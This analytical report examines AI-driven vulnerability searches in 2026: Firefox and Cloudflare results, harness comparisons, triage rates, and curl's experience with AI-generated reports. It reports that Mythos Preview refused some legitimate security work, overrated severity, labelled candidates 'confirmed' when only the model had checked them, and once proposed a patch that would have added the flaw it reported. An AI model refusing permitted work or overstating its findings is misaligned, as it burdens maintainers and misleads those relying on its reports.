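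Models do find logic errors. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* lists a two-factor login bypass in Gogs, a program for hosting code, alongside several memory errors in encryption software. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) describes a search of a production system written in TypeScript, a language in which classic memory errors are rare. The models found 265 distinct vulnerabilities that survived the study's review. The largest group, 68, were ways to bypass a policy or guardrail, and another 25 were failures to check who a user was or what that user was allowed to do. So logic errors are harder to prove than to suspect, and a team should expect to spend more human time on each.

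### What changes when the searcher owns the code

The owner of a codebase can make it easier to prove that a suspected flaw is real, because it has the source code, build instructions, existing tests and usually a trial copy of the system with dummy accounts. OpenAI says its scanning tool produces fewer false alarms when the customer supplies an environment tailored to the project, because the tool can then test a suspected flaw in the running system. The owner can also ask the engineer who wrote a function what it was supposed to do. An outsider may have only the compiled program, or a public repository without the private services it connects to.

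Mozilla also needs less proof of a bug because it owns the code. An outside researcher often needs an exploit to persuade a maintainer, but Mozilla can fix the code itself. It generally does not build exploits to find out whether attackers could use a bug, and prefers to spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. It often fixes minor bugs as well, partly as an extra layer of defence.

Public records suggest that software owners have gained the most so far. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many CVE entries for their own software in the first ten months of 2026 as a year earlier. From 2019 to 2025, that number had grown by a factor of at most 1.3 a year. Entries from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, grew by a factor of only 1.6 in 2026. Few entries name the tool used, so AI may not explain the whole difference, but the sudden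 rise in owners' entries is consistent with the arrival of better models. Anthropic reported that Claude Security customers had used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of the product's launch. The company attributed the speed largely to customers fixing their own code.

An owner can also search continuously. Mozilla started by scanning existing files and plans to have its system examine each change as a developer submits it. Flaws caught then never reach users, and the developer still remembers why they wrote the code that way.

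### Firefox: 271 fixes in one release

Mozilla's work with Anthropic began with a smaller, two-week search of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox* reports that the search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files. Firefox 148 contained the fixes. After receiving the first flaws from Anthropic in February, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Staff at first watched the model work and adjusted the prompts, then ran many jobs in parallel, still with Opus 4.6. They switched to Mythos Preview when it became available.

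Firefox 150, released on 21 April 2026, fixed 271 bugs found with Mythos Preview, about twelve times as many as the first search had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The share rated high was 66%, compared with 64% in the first search, so the new bugs were not noticeably more severe overall.

The new model surely deserves some of the credit for the twelvefold increase, which Anthropic presents as evidence of the model's ability. But Mozilla had also built a new harness and gained two months of practice, so the increase reflects all of these changes together. Mozilla has not said how many files the second search covered, or how many of the 271 bugs Opus 4.6 would have found with the same harness.

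Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs that normal use can trigger, such as visiting a web page, and it treats the typical signs of a memory error as sufficient evidence. A bug with this rating may not be enough for an attacker to take over the browser. Firefox has several layers of protection, so a real attack usually has to combine several bugs.

More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs, while others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases. The team had been working "around the clock" since February, according to Mozilla's announcement, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla has not published the total hours or the cost of running the models. The scale was not unusual. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes a sprint on the company's own systems that involved more than 250 people.

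In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. They included the 271 Mythos Preview bugs fixed in Firefox 150, 41 reported by outsiders, and 111 others that Mozilla found itself. Roughly a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview but were fixed in other releases, a third came from other models in the same harness, and a third came from older methods such as fuzzing. The CVE list has only three entries for the internal discoveries in Firefox 150 because Mozilla groups them. Those entries cover 316 bugs, including some found by other means.

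In earlier years, researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier around the part that displays web pages, by tampering with the templates from which JavaScript objects are made. Years after the first bugs of this kind, Mozilla locked those templates by default instead of fixing each case, which stopped the whole family of attacks, including any not yet discovered. The team was pleased to see in the logs that the model had tried this route many times without success.

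### Cloudflare: 2,000 bugs across more than 50 repositories

Cloudflare searched more widely, using Mythos Preview on more than fifty repositories. These included the software that runs customers' programs, carries their traffic and controls the network, as well as open-source projects that Cloudflare depends on. By late May, Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Those totals come from Anthropic's May update, which doesn't say who assigned the ratings. Cloudflare's own account describes the method at length but gives no bug total, cost or staff hours.

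One in five of Cloudflare's bugs was rated high or critical, compared with two in three of Mozilla's. A browser has to process whatever a hostile website sends it, and Mozilla's rules give a high rating to most memory errors that a page can trigger, so the larger share does not mean that Firefox is more dangerous. Cloudflare also tunes its harness to over-report so that it misses fewer flaws. The company says it triaged everything and fixed what needed fixing, so some of the 2,000 bugs may not have needed a fix.

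According to its account, models hedged many of their findings with words such as "possibly", and these far outnumbered the solid findings, although Mythos Preview did better than earlier models. A few patches the model wrote fixed the original bug but broke something else.

The partners' version of Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards of public models, but it still sometimes refused legitimate work. In one case it refused to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. In another it confirmed several serious memory errors but refused to write a demonstration. A harness that runs thousands of jobs should record every refusal and retry the job. Otherwise the team may assume the model found nothing in code that it had refused to examine.

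Since neither company has published its costs, a team planning a similar search has to make its own estimate. Pesoli and colleagues offer a simple formula:

cost per confirmed finding = (cost of producing candidates + cost of checking them) ÷ (number of candidates × share that are real)

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 candidates for $1,000, a reviewer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each, and half of them are real. Checking costs $50,000, so the 500 confirmed findings cost $102 each. Halving the reviewer's time would save $50 per finding, compared with $1 for halving the price of the model. A harness that supplies a working test with each candidate can therefore easily pay for itself by shortening review, even if it makes the model's part of the work several times more expensive.

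### How much the harness adds

Nobody has cleanly separated the harness's contribution from the model's. Lbath and colleagues rate complete systems, so their review cannot show which contributed more. Brian Grinstead, who helped lead Mozilla's effort, put the split at "a cheap 50/50" in a podcast, according to jc-aiwiki's *Mozilla Firefox Mythos security harness*. This is an informed guess, since he saw both parts at work. Cloudflare's experience also suggests that the harness contributes, because other leading models found many of the same bugs when run in it, though they usually stopped before building a complete exploit.

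Galea Curmi and Wilde come closest to measuring this. They used DeepSec, an open-source harness that picks out suspicious files, has an agent investigate them and then has the same model recheck the findings. They tested four models on about 150 files, using either a minimal prompt or a fuller one that listed types of vulnerability and common causes of false alarms. In a third version, they added a map of the code, made with the analysis tool CodeQL, that showed which functions call each other and how data moves between them. The table gives the average number of vulnerabilities per run that survived the study's review.

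| Model | Minimal prompt | Fuller prompt | Fuller prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 | 21.0 | 25.5 |

The fuller prompt helped every model, and GLM-5.1 most of all. The code map gave better results than the fuller prompt only for Gemma, the smallest of the four models. More context is not always better, and a team that changes its model should test its harness again. The fuller prompt also raised the cost of a GLM-5.1 run from $13 to about $71.

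These are rough results from two runs on one codebase, and a model's count could vary by up to a third between runs. Even the minimal version kept DeepSec's file selection and rechecking stage, so the experiment shows the value of better instructions and context, but not of the whole harness. A model given only the repository might have done much worse.

The same study tested 24 combinations of models and the software used to run them, and the best combination found 160 of the 265 vulnerabilities in two runs. Thirty-eight vulnerabilities were each found by only one model. On average, one run found 68% to 91% of what the same model found in two. GLM-5.3-Flash found slightly more per run than GPT-5.5, and its model use cost about 5 cents per vulnerability, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5.5. For many teams, several runs with different cheap models would probably find more vulnerabilities than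 a single run with an expensive one, provided they have the staff to check the results.

On a related task, the choice of harness affected token use more than performance. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could tell if a known flaw in a software component made the project that used it vulnerable. GPT-5.5 did somewhat better in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool than in the open-source alternative OpenCode, but used more than twice as many tokens. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini did about equally well in both, but used roughly four times as many tokens in Codex.

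### Shared tools

A team can start from existing tools. In May, Anthropic began offering qualifying customers the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview, including a harness and a threat-model builder. It has since published an open-source reference version, *defending-code-reference-harness*, which maps a codebase, searches it, verifies candidate vulnerabilities, writes reports and drafts patches, using any Claude model the team can access. As supplied, it uses a memory checker to look for memory errors in C and C++ code. That suits the volunteer's image library if it is written in one of those languages. The patient-record company would have to adapt the harness to look for missing permission checks.

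OpenAI's Codex Security is a finished product that requires less engineering. It connects to a customer's GitHub repositories and drafts a threat model, which the customer can correct. It then scans the code either all at once or one commit (a recorded set of changes) at a time. Where possible it tests its findings in isolation, and it proposes fixes. If a user changes the importance of a finding, later scans can take that into account. In 30 days of testing before its wider release in March, it scanned more than 1.2 million commits and identified 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. That is fewer than one critical finding per thousand commits, a volume most teams could read, though OpenAI did not say how many of the findings customers confirmed.

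Cisco, another Glasswing partner, shared a design instead of a program because its own code depends too heavily on its internal systems to run elsewhere. Cisco's *Announcing Foundry Security Spec* describes eight core roles for agents, including mapping the code, detecting flaws and validating them. The specification also contains about 130 requirements, with reasons, and eleven overriding principles, each based on a failure that Cisco had to fix in its own system. One practical consequence of the principles is that safety limits belong in the system around the model, since the model may at some point fail to follow its prompt. A team gives the specification to a coding agent, which builds a version for the team's own environment.

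The specification also covers when to stop searching. A model can always produce another candidate, and an empty result doesn't prove that the code is clean. Under Cisco's rule, a search ends only when it has covered a minimum share of the code, set in advance by the operator, and further searching finds too little to justify its cost. Both conditions are needed because a team that has stopped finding flaws may have searched the same few places repeatedly, and a single pass over all the code will miss flaws that a second run would have found.

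## Checking findings and rating their severity

After a search, the defender must decide which candidate vulnerabilities deserve a maintainer's time. For the open-source code that Anthropic scans, six outside security firms do most of this triage and write the reports for maintainers. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates that Claude models had produced, or about 17%. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace.

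### What a reviewer has to find out

Triagers check whether a flaw reproduces, whether an attacker can reach it, whether it crosses the project's security boundary, and whether anyone already knows about it. They also assess how much harm it could do.

To reproduce a flaw, the reviewer builds the affected version of the program, supplies the input that should trigger the problem and watches what happens. With a good test from the harness, this may take minutes. But a successful test shows only that the program behaves as the candidate describes. The test may call an internal function with values the rest of the program would never pass to it.

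Suppose a model finds that a hospital's patient-record software crashes when its settings file contains a very long line. The crash is easy to reproduce, but if only administrators can edit the file, an outsider can't trigger it, and an administrator who wants to stop the program can just switch it off. The same mistake in the code that opens medical images would be urgent, because images arrive from other clinics.

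Even a flaw that an attacker can reach may lie outside the project's security boundary, which separates what the project promises to protect from what it leaves to its users. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool and library for transferring data over the internet, often receive reports of strange behaviour that their documentation already describes. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in the *Tag Archives* of daniel.haxx.se that a documented problem is probably not a vulnerability. A reviewer therefore has to read the manual as well as the code. Few users read every warning, so it can still be worth suggesting a safer design, but not as a vulnerability report.

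The longer a candidate flaw waits to be reported, the more likely it is to be already known. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. All 18 could have reproduced on the version the model had searched. Anthropic says it looks for existing fixes before writing a report, but it also sends some reports without the full review. Rerunning the test on the newest version just before sending the report would catch many of these cases with little extra work.

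The answer to the last question, about harm, depends on what an attacker gains and what they need beforehand. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that runs long business processes and keeps different users' work in separate namespaces. Mythos Preview rated the flaw critical because an attacker could control processes in other namespaces. Temporal's maintainers gave it a low score, 2.3 out of 10. The attacker would already need a namespace with a privileged internal credential, and could affect only processes they knew about.

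In the storage software MinIO, the model rated another flaw critical, an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers settled on medium. The attack required the cluster's most powerful credential and only let the attacker read data. In both cases the model had found a real flaw but misjudged how much access an attacker would need first. The access needed is hard to work out from source code alone, because it depends on how people install the software and whom they trust with its credentials.

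### The projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws

In May 2026 Anthropic published the first large set of triage results. Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidates in open-source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be both real and high or critical. The other 493 real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

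Anthropic used the 62.4% to estimate how many serious vulnerabilities the full set would yield:

6,202 × (1,094 ÷ 1,752) ≈ 3,870

The "nearly 3,900" serious vulnerabilities in its announcement is an estimate. Only 1,094 had been confirmed as serious. The rest were projected from the 4,450 candidates still awaiting review, on the assumption that they would be confirmed at the same rate as those already reviewed. At half that rate, the total would be about 2,480.

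By May, the firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates across all severities and judged 90.8% real. Echo, a software supply chain company that compiled the figures for Help Net Security, doubts that these candidates were a random selection. The model had rated about 1,750 of them high or critical, so only about 150 came from the nearly 17,000 with lower ratings. Reviewers had therefore checked 28% of the high or critical candidates and less than 1% of the rest, which makes the 90.8% almost useless as a guide to the lower-rated ones.

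The projection avoids that problem, since it covers only candidates the model rated high or critical. But if Anthropic sent out the clearest cases in that group first, such as those with a working exploit, the rest would probably do worse.

Between May and November the firms reviewed another 4,476 candidates and judged 95.7% of them real. If they had started with the best candidates, that share should have fallen. This is only a partial test, because the later reviews covered all severities and newer models had joined the search. The firms may therefore have been checking new candidates while many of those from May stayed in the queue. The estimate of how many candidates are real seems fairly safe, but the number that are serious is less certain because it also depends on who rates them.

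### What counts towards 94.2%

By November the firms had judged 6,009 of 6,376 reviewed candidates to be real, a true positive rate of 94.2%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the rate to include duplicates, which are real bugs that somebody had already reported, and "won't fix" findings. The latter are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to repair, perhaps because they fall outside the project's threat model or the faulty code rarely runs. A candidate can therefore fail the questions about reach, boundary and novelty and still count as a true positive.

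Anthropic uses this definition because the firms finish their review before the maintainer sees the report, when nobody knows yet what the maintainer will decide. The rate is useful for measuring how often the model reports a problem that does not exist, which a programme needs to know when deciding how many reviewers to hire. It is a poor guide to how many new flaws maintainers will fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take a long time to appear. It also concedes that a firm may sometimes mark a finding real or false by mistake.

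Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and has followed Glasswing critically since its launch. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questioned how the true positive rate could rise while the ledger showed 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries. VulnCheck took the duplicates as evidence that other people had found the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited.

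That interpretation doesn't fit Anthropic's glossary. In the ledger, a duplicate is an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if outsiders already knew about the bug, or if an edit to the finding's details created a new entry. Subtracting these entries from the 6,009 wouldn't correct the rate, because the ledger includes many reports that no outside firm reviewed. VulnCheck is right that a rate which counts duplicates needs explaining, but the ledger doesn't show that the 94.2% is false.

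In *Glasswing*, written for the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's dashboard and noted that the rate covers only the candidates that the firms reviewed. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the other 83%.

### Why severity ratings disagree

Anthropic publishes a table comparing the model's ratings with the firms' for 1,868 findings in the ledger. Each row covers the findings that the model gave a particular rating and shows how the firms rated them.

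| Model's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The model's and the firm's severity ratings matched in 88.0% of cases. When they differed, the firm's rating was lower three times out of four. Agreement was weakest on the model's critical ratings, of which the firms kept only 56%, compared with 96% of its high ratings. A programme short of reviewers should therefore recheck the critical ratings first, especially as they are the most likely to make maintainers respond urgently.

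The overall agreement probably overstates the model's accuracy in rating severity. Of the findings in this table that the model rated high or critical, the firms also rated 96% high or critical. Among the flaws confirmed as real by May, the share was only 69%. Better models may account for some of the improvement. But Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, so a flaw that a firm has downgraded may not be in the ledger yet, and would then be missing from the comparison.

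Maintainers disagreed with the model much more. In early September, Garrity compared their ratings for the ledger findings that both had rated. The model had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that severely.

The comparison covers only findings that Anthropic selected for reporting, with priority for serious ones, and that maintainers then rated, usually in a published security advisory. The 91.5% therefore applies only to this group. In May, the model rated only 27% of all its candidates high or critical. The comparison also leaves out flaws that maintainers dismissed without a rating or fixed without an advisory. Including the dismissed ones would probably have widened the gap. The group was also probably small, since the ledger listed only 202 findings as fixed at the time.

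VulnCheck has a commercial interest in persuading people that they need better vulnerability data than the AI companies provide, and Garrity's post ends with an advertisement for the company's products. Still, the ratings came from Anthropic's own ledger, and Echo found the same tendency in a smaller comparison of 27 CVEs from Anthropic's open-source work. Mythos Preview had rated 23 of them high or critical, while maintainers and independent scorers rated 17 that highly. They agreed with only one of the model's eight critical ratings. The model had overrated 13 flaws and underrated one, in the data-processing tool jq.

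Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that the model doesn't have when it assigns a rating. The outside firms consider some of this context, but they rarely know a project as well as its maintainers do. The maintainer's rating is therefore the best of the three for most purposes, though it isn't always right. Maintainers may prefer a low rating because a high one means urgent work and bad publicity. They also can't know every way people use their software, and Stenberg says curl's team rates flaws purely from the project's point of view for this reason. A hospital that relies on the software in an unusual way may have to treat a low-rated flaw as urgent.

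### curl in spring: five findings become one

Stenberg has described curl's experience with Anthropic's models in more detail than any other maintainer has described theirs. curl contains about 176,000 lines of C and runs on more than 20 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Anthropic offered him access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. He signed the contract but never received access, and someone who already had the model eventually ran the search for him.

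According to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the results came on 6 May 2026 and listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities", though only the model had confirmed them. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives because they described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentioned.

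According to its own notes, the model rechecked every candidate by reading the source code. That could confirm what the code did, but the three false positives were wrong because curl's developers had never promised different behaviour. Also comparing each candidate with the documentation might have removed them before anyone at curl spent time on them.

The model also described about twenty bugs that it did not consider vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any false positives among them. So it was better at noticing faulty code than at recognising when a fault mattered for security.

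Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing, though he thought AI tools in general were much better than older code analysers. curl was a hard test for Mythos Preview because its developers had fuzzed it for years, and other AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months.

### curl in autumn: 45 reports

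By late August, Stenberg had written that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE, a rival security company, then sent the project 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026). AISLE has an interest in promoting this account, but Stenberg's posts document the earlier empty results.

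On 15 September Anthropic reported a vulnerability in curl that one of its researchers had found with OSS Scanner, the company's service for searching open-source projects. When a user uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could make curl use memory it had already freed, and might then run its own code on the user's machine. curl's team confirmed the flaw within hours and rated it high but not critical. It was only the third high rating since 2021. A successful attack needed an upload of about the right size, knowledge of the victim's system and a particular arrangement of memory. The most likely result was a crash.

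At the end of October another maintainer enrolled curl in the scanner's regular service, where projects triage the findings themselves. On 5 November an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the model had rated one medium and 44 low. Each came with a report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many also had a suggested patch. Stenberg posted them as public issues over several days to spread the load on his team.

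VulnCheck and Infosecurity Magazine (2026) both reported an early count of the first 34 he had published. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. On 18 November, Stenberg (2026) gave the verdict on all 45 in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were what curl calls "just a bug", three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. The confirmed total had dropped from six to five, so the team had evidently changed its mind about at least one report.

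The completely wrong report included a patch for code that was already correct. A maintainer who trusted the model and applied the patch without checking it would have added to curl the same vulnerability the report warned about.

The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what deserves a low rating. Stenberg complains that AI tools combine curl's many options in ways no real application would, then treat any unexpected result as a vulnerability. Giving such a case a CVE creates work for everyone who has to respond to it and protects nobody. Under curl's older rules, a few more of the 45 would probably have counted.

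Even allowing for that, 80% of these reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but thought far too many bugs were labelled as vulnerabilities. The fixes will improve curl, but he may reconsider taking part if the findings remain so trivial. He objects mostly to the label, because a suspected vulnerability requires a security assessment that an ordinary bug does not.

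### How 94% and 11% can both be true

Much of the gap between Anthropic's rate and curl's results comes from what each side counts. The firms say 94% of the candidates they review are real, while curl's maintainers accepted only 11%.

| Group reviewed | Who judged | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,376 candidates, to November | Outside firms | Real flaws, including duplicates and those maintainers won't fix | 94.2% |
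| 1,752 candidates the model rated high or critical, to May | Outside firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic | Real flaws of high or critical severity | 62.4% |
| 45 curl reports, November | curl's maintainers | Any real problem, including ordinary bugs | 91.1% |
| The same 45 reports | curl's maintainers | Vulnerabilities | 11.1% |

The last two rows cover the same reports, assessed by the same judges. The model was right 41 times out of 45 if ordinary bugs count as successes, which is almost as often as in the firms' reviews, but only five times if the bug must be a vulnerability. The firms are supposed to confirm vulnerabilities, so they would presumably have rejected some of curl's ordinary bugs. But their definition of a vulnerability, unlike curl's, can include flaws that a maintainer would call harmless.

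Anthropic's firms concentrate on candidates that the model rates high or critical, whereas nearly all of curl's autumn reports were rated low from the start. Disagreement is much more likely over low-rated reports, because the line between a minor vulnerability and an ordinary bug is thin. The 45 reports are not included in the 94.2%, because they arrived three days after Anthropic's count and went straight to the maintainers. Adding them under curl's strict definition would have lowered the rate only to 93.7%, since one project's poor results can have little effect on an average based on thousands of findings.

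curl's history matters too. The cleaner a program is, the larger the share of false alarms a search will produce, even if the model is equally good at its job. Imagine a model that flags nine out of ten real vulnerabilities and one out of a hundred harmless functions. In a neglected program with 10,000 functions and 500 vulnerabilities, it would produce 450 correct candidates and 95 false alarms, so 83% would be real. In a well-tested program of the same size with only ten vulnerabilities, it would produce nine correct candidates and about 100 false alarms, and only 8% would be real.

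So neither figure is a good forecast for the next project. The medical-image library has probably had far less testing than curl, so the volunteer who maintains it should expect more than 11% of reports to be real vulnerabilities, but shouldn't count on 94% if the reports arrive without outside review. A search with a low rate can still be worthwhile, since the flaw that Anthropic reported to curl in September mattered more than all 45 reports in November.

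### What a programme should publish

Anthropic already publishes more about its triage than most programmes would. For every finding in the ledger, it posts a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details that changes if a single letter of them does. When Anthropic later publishes the details, outsiders can recompute the hash to check that they match. The details include the model's rating and any rating a firm had given by the time the hash was computed, so the company can't change those ratings unnoticed. Anthropic also explains its corrections. In November it lowered three of its totals because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates of its own.

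But the hashes can't show that a finding is real, and outsiders still can't recompute the 94.2%. The ledger is for findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it leaves out the 367 candidates that the firms rejected. It shows a firm's severity rating for only 1,868 findings, less than a third of the 6,009 that the firms judged real. A programme that wants people to trust its rate should publish an entry for every reviewed candidate, with the verdict and the reason. Entries for unpatched flaws can omit the project's name and the technical details. The programme should also give separate totals for ordinary bugs, known flaws and flaws outside the security boundary, so that readers can decide what to count.

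The best way to address doubts about selection is to review a random sample. A programme could draw 400 candidates at random from everything its model has produced and ask the outside firms to review them. If about 90% were real, the margin of error would be roughly plus or minus three percentage points. Anthropic's firms have already reviewed nearly 16 times as many candidates, so the extra work would be modest. The sample should include low-rated candidates in proportion to their numbers, or the programme should publish a separate rate for each severity.

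Programmes should publish a separate rate for maintainers' verdicts. To calculate it fairly, a programme could take every report it sent in a given month, wait perhaps 90 days and then publish how many the maintainers accepted, rejected or left unanswered. Counting only the reports that led to an advisory would leave out most of the disagreements. Reports sent without human review need their own figure, because the maintainer has to do the triage.

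To check severity ratings, outsiders need all three ratings for the same findings and the reasons behind them, such as what access an attacker must already have. Garrity complains that Anthropic's ledger omits the individual judgements that make up a severity score, so nobody can see where the model and the maintainer disagreed. The programme should also state whether reviewers saw the model's rating before choosing their own, because people tend to stay close to a number they have already seen.

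curl goes further for minor flaws. Each of the 45 reports is a public issue with a label for the maintainers' verdict, and anyone who disagrees can argue for a different one. A partner programme can't be that open about serious flaws that still lack a patch. It could do the same for flaws that maintainers have fixed and, once the maintainer agrees, for the candidates that its reviewers rejected.

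## Reporting flaws to open-source maintainers

When Anthropic finds a flaw in an open-source project that it scans but doesn't maintain, it can send the maintainers a private report, but they decide whether to read it, whether they agree and when to act. Many are volunteers, and some never asked anyone to search their code. Mozilla had more control when it found a flaw in Firefox, because it could assign an engineer, choose a fix and decide when to ship it.

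By late November 2026, Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), but it knew of only 629 patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. The two totals aren't quite comparable, since an internal security issue can be as small as a wrong setting. Still, the gap suggests how much it matters that a company can order repairs to its own systems but has to persuade open-source maintainers to fix theirs.

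Suppose the volunteer who maintains the medical-image library receives seven reports, about the average for the projects Anthropic has contacted, in one evening. If each takes half an hour to check, the volunteer spends three and a half hours on them before fixing anything. How much of that time is wasted depends largely on who sent the reports.

### Checked and unchecked reports

By 2 November 2026, maintainers had received 5,087 reports from Anthropic. Anthropic's outside security firms had reviewed 1,862 of these before they were sent. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 (about 63%) directly, without outside review, and warns that they may contain false positives.

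A maintainer who asks for unchecked findings has agreed to triage them. In May, Anthropic described all 1,129 of its direct reports as sent at the maintainers' request. By November, its label for these reports no longer mentioned a request. Anthropic now says it sends some findings directly and "also" does so when maintainers ask, which implies that some maintainers received findings without asking. It doesn't say how many.

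The practice also fits poorly with Anthropic's reporting policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, under which a human researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before Anthropic reports it. Anthropic's staff may have looked at some of the direct reports, but a maintainer can't count on that.

Direct reporting is much faster, though. Between 22 May and 2 November the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day, while the models produced about 91. Even if the models had stopped then, the firms would have needed about three years to review the remaining 31,590 at that pace. Confirmed flaws can also wait a long time to be reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009, more than three times as many as Anthropic had reported after review. Some of the unreported flaws were already known or unlikely ever to be fixed, but Anthropic says it has yet to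 report many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity.

### What to send and how fast

Anthropic labels reports that began with an AI model, but the label doesn't help a maintainer judge how much checking remains. A sender should also say whether a person reproduced the flaw, and on which version of the software.

A working test saves maintainers more time than anything else in a report. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, as saying that a real exploit makes a report "basically job done" for an engineer, who can verify it right away. The exploit shows whether the flaw exists, but someone still has to write the fix.

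When Anthropic's tools produce a possible patch, the company includes it, says where it came from and offers to help make it ready for release. These patches vary in usefulness. In curl's autumn batch of 45 reports, Stenberg found a few that were almost exactly right, but more often the team had to work through a long report and write the fix itself. He finds AI-written reports too long even when the flaw is simple, and thinks people still write better ones. Senders should be able to fix this easily by putting the affected version, the attacker's starting point, the consequence and the test on half a page, and the rest in an attachment.

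Under its policy, Anthropic also tries to agree with maintainers on a rate they can sustain before sending many findings to one project. It makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already using. If the two sides disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating.

If a maintainer doesn't respond to a report, Anthropic currently waits 30 days before contacting an outside coordinator. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, it will aim to do so after 15 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). If the maintainer still doesn't respond, the company will publish the flaw when the disclosure deadline expires.

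Fifteen days is short for a volunteer, who could be away for nearly all of it on a two-week holiday. A coordinator may find a working email address or another person with authority to change the code, but it can't make a maintainer write a patch. Maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the reports in Anthropic's November figures. Many of these were probably recent, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without replying, but a coordinator would struggle with even a few hundred unanswered reports at once.

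### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic's counts allow a comparison of how far findings had progressed in May and in November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 (6.9% of candidates) | 5,087 (13.4% of candidates) |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (90.9% of reports) | 3,635 (71.5% of reports) |
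| Patched | 97 (6.1% of reports) | 629 (12.4% of reports) |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

About four in a thousand candidates had led to a patch by May, and about 17 in a thousand by November. Most candidates that don't lead to a patch stall before a maintainer is involved. In November, nearly 33,000 candidates were unreported, mostly because nobody had reviewed them. For the flaws that Anthropic reported, the longest delay is between a maintainer's reply and a patch. The 629 patches equal 17% of the acknowledged reports, but that is only a rough success rate because Anthropic also counts patches from maintainers who never replied.

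The share of reports with a patch doubled in just over five months, but the number without one tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, because Anthropic sent reports much faster than maintainers fixed the flaws. The pace of repair hardly changed. Anthropic knew of about 24 new patches a week from late May to late August and about 21 a week after that.

The fall in acknowledgements is harder to interpret. Maintainers have had less time to answer the newer reports, and the programme now covers more than twice as many projects, some of which may have nobody reading security mail. Most of the May reports also went to maintainers who had asked for findings and so were likely to reply.

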